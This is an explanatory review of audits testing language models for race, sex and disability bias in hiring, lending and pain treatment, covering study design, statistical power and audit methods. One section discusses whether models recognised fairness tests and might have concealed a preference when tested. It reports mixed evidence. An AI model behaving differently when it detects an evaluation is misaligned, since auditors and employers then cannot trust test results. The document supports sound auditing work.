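Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training, which teaches models to behave as people want, first reversed the bias and then began to remove it. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) supports the claim that this training reversed the bias. Its 29 models favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones, and the study traced all three effects to that stage of training. Correcting one bias can therefore leave or worsen another. The evidence that the training then began to remove the bias is weaker. It comes mainly from OpenAI's models, where the gap went from 2.12 points in favour of white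 names to 0.61 in favour of Black names and then to almost nothing. The claim that models used to favour white names also depends on a single model from 2023.

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B treated the two candidates differently in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, though its net gap was only 3.01 points. That gap implies that it chose only the Black candidate in about 2,180 of these pairs and only the white candidate in about 1,460. If the similarity metric ignores names, all 3,643 look like violations of individual fairness, because the researchers had set the model to give its most likely answer every time, which rules out random sampling as the cause. But the audit cannot show how many of these differences came from race and how many from the model's response to a particular name, because it had no pairs with two white names or two Black names.

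The prompt also differed from how many employers would use a model. It presented candidates as short structured records and required a one-word answer, and the researchers switched off the step-by-step reasoning that newer models can do before answering. A recruiter might instead ask for a score with reasons, or for the best five of 200 applicants. Gao and colleagues measured very precisely how models answer one question, with an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.4 points if 6% of pairs split, but that precision doesn't extend to other questions.

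### Software that ranks applicants

Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the whole audit in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. Most of the team work for the recruitment company ManpowerGroup. Their language models write neutral CVs and then rewrite each one nine times with different personal details. A separate model scores how closely each CV matches the job. The software then ranks the candidates and produces a report that marks every measure "pass", "investigate" or "fail".

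They demonstrated it with five jobs and 100 candidates. Of 90 results, 86 passed, four needed investigation and none failed. The team describe this as a worked example, not a test of any system in use, and the design could hide discrimination in several ways.

Each version changes two to four traits at once. For example, one turns a young man who lives nearby into an older woman who lives far away and also speaks English. If the software penalised age and rewarded English, the two effects could cancel out.

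The software also ranks each version only against other candidates with the same changes. If it took ten points off every disabled candidate, their order would stay the same, and the software would pass every measure based on rank. Only the comparison of raw scores would reveal the penalty. In the actual test, those scores barely changed, and the small changes were increases.

The thresholds are also lenient. In the worst versions, 3.2% of candidates moved into or out of the top ten, which passes because it is below 5%. But with 100 candidates for each of the five jobs, that is 16 moves, so eight of the 50 shortlisted candidates, or 16%, lost their places. Some of this movement may have nothing to do with identity, because a language model had rewritten the CVs. To check, the team would need to rewrite CVs without changing any personal details and measure how far those candidates moved.

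### Painkillers and the noise floor

Young and Matthews measured that background movement directly. They gave medical cases to 17 language models, some with several settings, for a total of 24 configurations. Each patient was a white, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. Some prompts stated race and sex, while others conveyed them through a name, though pronouns also revealed sex in one set of cases. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. Young and Matthews compared the responses for each patient with those for a white man who had the same condition.

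Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get different answers. Young and Matthews call the rate of such changes the noise floor. One model, Ministral 14B, changed its decision about a strong opioid in 17.1% of pairs of identical prompts that stated the patient's race and sex, and in 18.8% of pairs in which the patient's identity also changed. An auditor who reported only the second figure would make the model look badly biased, when most of that figure reflects inconsistency.

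None of the 1,386 comparisons in the main study remained significant after Young and Matthews corrected for the number of tests. When they corrected only within each configuration, six remained significant, and all six favoured Black patients. In the most extreme prescribing comparison among the six, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to white men.

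Young and Matthews also asked how large a difference the data could rule out. For pain ratings on 50 cases written by a clinician, they could rule out a gap of more than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons. The opioid results are much less reassuring, because they could not rule out gaps that a hospital would want to know about. For offering an opioid, the smallest gap they could rule out in every comparison was 16 percentage points, and in a smaller first study they could not rule out gaps of about 20 points.

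Some tests could never have found a bias. In a pilot, the case notes included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models repeated that number every time. Young and Matthews removed the rating. In the main study, more than half the configurations that answered the clinician's cases offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time. When a model prescribes to nearly everyone, a test has little chance of detecting a bias.

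The choice of model affected the answers far more than the patient's identity did. The share of answers that gave the white man the high dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations. Letting a model reason before answering also changed how often it prescribed, so a result for one setting may not hold for another.

### Why do audits of the same kind disagree?

Published audits of hiring by language models contradict one another. Some find that models favour women and minorities, while others find penalties for minority applicants. Both groups include studies that show the model one application at a time. The studies differ in their models, CVs, names and questions all at once, so comparing them does not reveal which difference explains the conflicting results.

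Martin Lukk proposed an explanation in 2026, based on requests for charitable aid. The models he tested favoured minority claimants when they rated requests one by one, but penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side. If the question's format generally has this effect, two auditors could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested this idea in hiring, lending and medical triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. In each field, they paired each of 12 unnamed profiles with 40 names. Each name signalled a sex and one of four racial groups.

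The models judged the profiles in three formats. They rated one application from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision on one application, or ranked four applications with ties allowed. For the rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran used four kinds of list:

| List | Applications | What differed besides quality |
|---|---|---|
| Open test | Four copies of one profile | Race, through the name |
| Open comparison | Four copies of one profile | A hobby or a similar neighbourhood |
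| Disguised test | Four profiles of different quality | Race, through the name |
| Disguised comparison | Four profiles of different quality | Names from one group, with invented group labels |

In the disguised test, each race appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every place on the list. No single list looked like a test of race, but any effect of race would still show across many lists. The disguised comparison contained no difference in race, so it showed how often the method would find a racial difference by mistake.

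Vohra and Ravikiran did not find Lukk's reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons, which covered four groups in three fields and three formats, was significant after correction. In the yes-or-no format for hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of candidates, and the rates for Black and white names differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

The ratings showed a possible small advantage for Black names, of 0.047 points on the five-point scale in hiring and 0.045 in lending. The uncorrected 95% interval excluded zero both times. This advantage is about half the size of the one Lukk found and in the same direction as in most of Gao and colleagues' later models, so it is reasonable to infer a small preference for Black names in ratings. When Vohra and Ravikiran let two of the models reason first, those models' advantage for Black names in hiring fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

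### How small a gap could the study detect?

To check that their method could find discrimination, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities of known size in the triage rankings and ran the usual analysis. It detected disparities of 0.50 and 0.25, estimating them as 0.48 and 0.19. The disparities under dispute are closer in size to the other two they planted, 0.10 and 0.05, which the analysis estimated as 0.08 and 0.03 but could not distinguish from zero.

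The next table shows the smallest gap that the study had an 80% chance of detecting.

| Field | Rating, on a scale of 1 to 5 | Ranking, in list positions |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.064 | 0.074 |
| Lending | 0.042 | 0.132 |
| Triage | 0.026 | 0.232 |

Lukk's advantage in ratings was 0.090 points, above the limit in all three fields. His largest penalty in rankings was 0.067 positions. The study could easily have missed a penalty of that size in lending and triage, so its null result for rankings in those fields is weak evidence against one.

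The hiring result is firmer because Vohra and Ravikiran collected more data. Their first 150 disguised hiring lists gave a detection limit of 0.251 positions. After seeing that result, they added 600 more lists. The combined data gave an estimated difference of 0.008 positions between Black and white names, with a 90% interval from about −0.04 to 0.05. Both ends are smaller in size than Lukk's 0.067, so a ranking effect that large for Black names in hiring is unlikely. But Lukk's largest penalty was for Asian names, and Vohra and Ravikiran give no equally tight limit for those.

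Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's original requests through the same five models. The estimates were in the directions he had reported, though both intervals included zero. The reversal may come from something about the charity requests or from Lukk's method of forcing models to rank without ties.

### Models that recognise a test

In every open test of race, the models gave all four candidates the same rank. They may have recognized the test and hidden a preference. Vohra and Ravikiran later showed the models the requests and asked what they had been for. The models picked "a test of fairness or demographic bias" every time from a list of options, and described 89% of the requests that way when answering in their own words.

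However, the models also tied the four copies in every list where they differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and described those lists as fairness tests just as often. Four nearly identical applications are unusual, and a tie is the correct answer whether or not anyone is testing. The open lists therefore show only that this kind of test could not have found a preference, not whether the models would have hidden one.

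The disguise seems to have worked. When the models answered in their own words, they identified only 2% of the disguised tests as fairness tests, and none of the single applications. When they chose from a list of options, they labeled 70% of the disguised tests as fairness tests, but also 74% of the disguised comparisons, which contained no racial difference, so the list itself had suggested the answer.

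Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, used pairs of equally qualified candidates with differently worded CVs. Models were allowed to choose neither candidate but often failed to do so. In some occupations, such as software engineering, some models chose Black candidates and women more often. Rewording the CVs makes the test harder to recognise, but the wording, and not just the name, can then affect the model's choice, so many pairs are needed to average out the effect of wording.

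### The order of the list

Vohra and Ravikiran found that the first candidate on a disguised list gained 0.11 positions on average, or one place on one list in nine. The standardised effect was 0.094, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or sex. Position mattered about as much as race or sex, but the estimates are too uncertain to show that it mattered more.

Position can matter far more when a model has to choose between candidates. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked small models which of two given names better fitted a sentence, such as one about a 20th high-school reunion. The models were between 2.5 and 22 times as likely to pick the name listed first as the one listed second. The sex, age and popularity of the names had smaller effects, and race had the smallest. The task is artificial and far from hiring, but it shows how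 a forced choice between near-equals can favour whoever is listed first. If an auditor always listed the white candidate first, the effect of order would look like racism.

Other details of the format can also decide the result. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) compares four audits of two decision-making models called Jev and Laya. One swapped pronouns and found that 1% to 18% of verdicts about occupations changed. Another found no demographic effect in Jev, which it attributed to the model's preference for the first option and its frequent "don't know" answers. In a third, removing the "don't know" option replaced those answers with confident stereotypes. The fourth found that prompts designed to cause bias changed the probabilities Jev reported without changing the option it selected. Auditors checking individual fairness should therefore record those probabilities where the system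 provides them.

### What does a name tell a model?

A model, like an employer, may not associate a name with a group, and Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure which groups their models associated with the names. An auditor can easily prompt the model in a separate session for the group it associates with each name, but this would not show whether the model makes that association when it processes a CV.

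Using a single name to represent a group can also mislead. In Young and Matthews's first study, Google's Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate white men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's. Nearly all the difference came from one of the two white men, Greg Baker. Other patients scored on average 0.13 points higher than Baker, but only 0.01 higher than the other white man, Todd Walsh. A study that used only Baker's name for white men would have reported a bias against them.

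Stating a person's race gives a clearer signal than a name does, but may make a model respond more cautiously. Young and Matthews expected names to reveal a bias that explicit labels concealed, but found no sign of this. All six of their results in favour of Black patients came from explicit labels, which fits with labels prompting more caution, although one of the differences was almost as large with names. They also cite a study of 14.8 million prompts by Manuel Tonneau and colleagues, in which different signals for the same group had only partly overlapping effects. Testing with one signal therefore can't rule out bias against a group.

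Removing names from CVs does not make applicants anonymous. *Beyond the Name* (2026) gave nine open models CVs without names, keeping the stated languages the same, and asked them to identify each applicant's ethnic or cultural group. The models were right about 76% of the time overall, and always right when the clues were strongest. With the faintest clues, the best model was right 69% of the time and the worst 9%, so a test with only strong clues would have shown no difference among the nine.

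The result depends on the trait and the CVs. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) used language models to write German CVs, then made them anonymous and gender-neutral. The applicant's sex was still easy to recover from a small set of words, while clues to ethnicity were weak. Those words reflect how language models write about men and women, so real applicants may leave different clues.

A model may be able to infer an applicant's group without using it in a decision. If the model does use it, a test that changes only the name will miss any bias that comes through schools, associations or wording. Nor does putting a typically white name on a CV that mentions a Black students' association create a convincing white applicant. An auditor can change the name and these other signals together in some tests and separately in others, as long as the qualifications stay equal.

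### Testing a tool that an employer uses

Employers use language models as part of larger hiring tools. Such a tool may extract text from a file, add the company's own instructions, score the applicant and pass only the highest scorers to a recruiter. Any of these steps can create or remove a gap between matched applicants. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tested four models that showed little bias with a simple prompt but began to favour Black and female applicants when the researchers added realistic details about the company. An audit should therefore send complete applications through the same prompt, settings and software as real ones, and record the result at each step.

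The employer or the supplier can most easily send matched applications to the software. An outside investigator may see only the final reply, and would then be testing the software and the recruiter together. Suppliers can change a model without notice, so an audit should record the version and date, and be repeated after every important change.

The auditor should test every format the tool uses. If a tool scores applicants one at a time and then ranks the top 20, the auditor should test both the scoring and the ranking, with each group appearing equally often in each position on the list. Not every change in format matters, however. Vohra and Ravikiran got much the same results when models submitted decisions through a software command instead of writing them as text.

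The audit needs several controls. Sending some applications twice shows how often the tool gives different results for the same application. Planting a known disparity in the results shows whether the analysis would find a real one, and how large a gap must be for the analysis to detect it. The auditor should also remove a required qualification from some CVs and check that the tool rates them lower, because a tool that picked applicants at random would show no average gap between groups but would be unfit for hiring. In tests by Castleman and colleagues, even Claude Sonnet 4, a strong performer, did not choose the better-qualified candidate in 4% of pairs.

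Finally, the auditor has to check that every group's names appeared on the same applications, including in any smaller test added later. Vohra and Ravikiran made this mistake when they reran part of the hiring test with new instructions to find out whether the prompt's wording mattered. One version seemed to penalise Black names by 0.32 points on the five-point scale, but their schedule for pairing names with profiles had given the Black names weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96 points, while the ones with white names averaged 3.39. When they compared the same applications across groups, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01 points.
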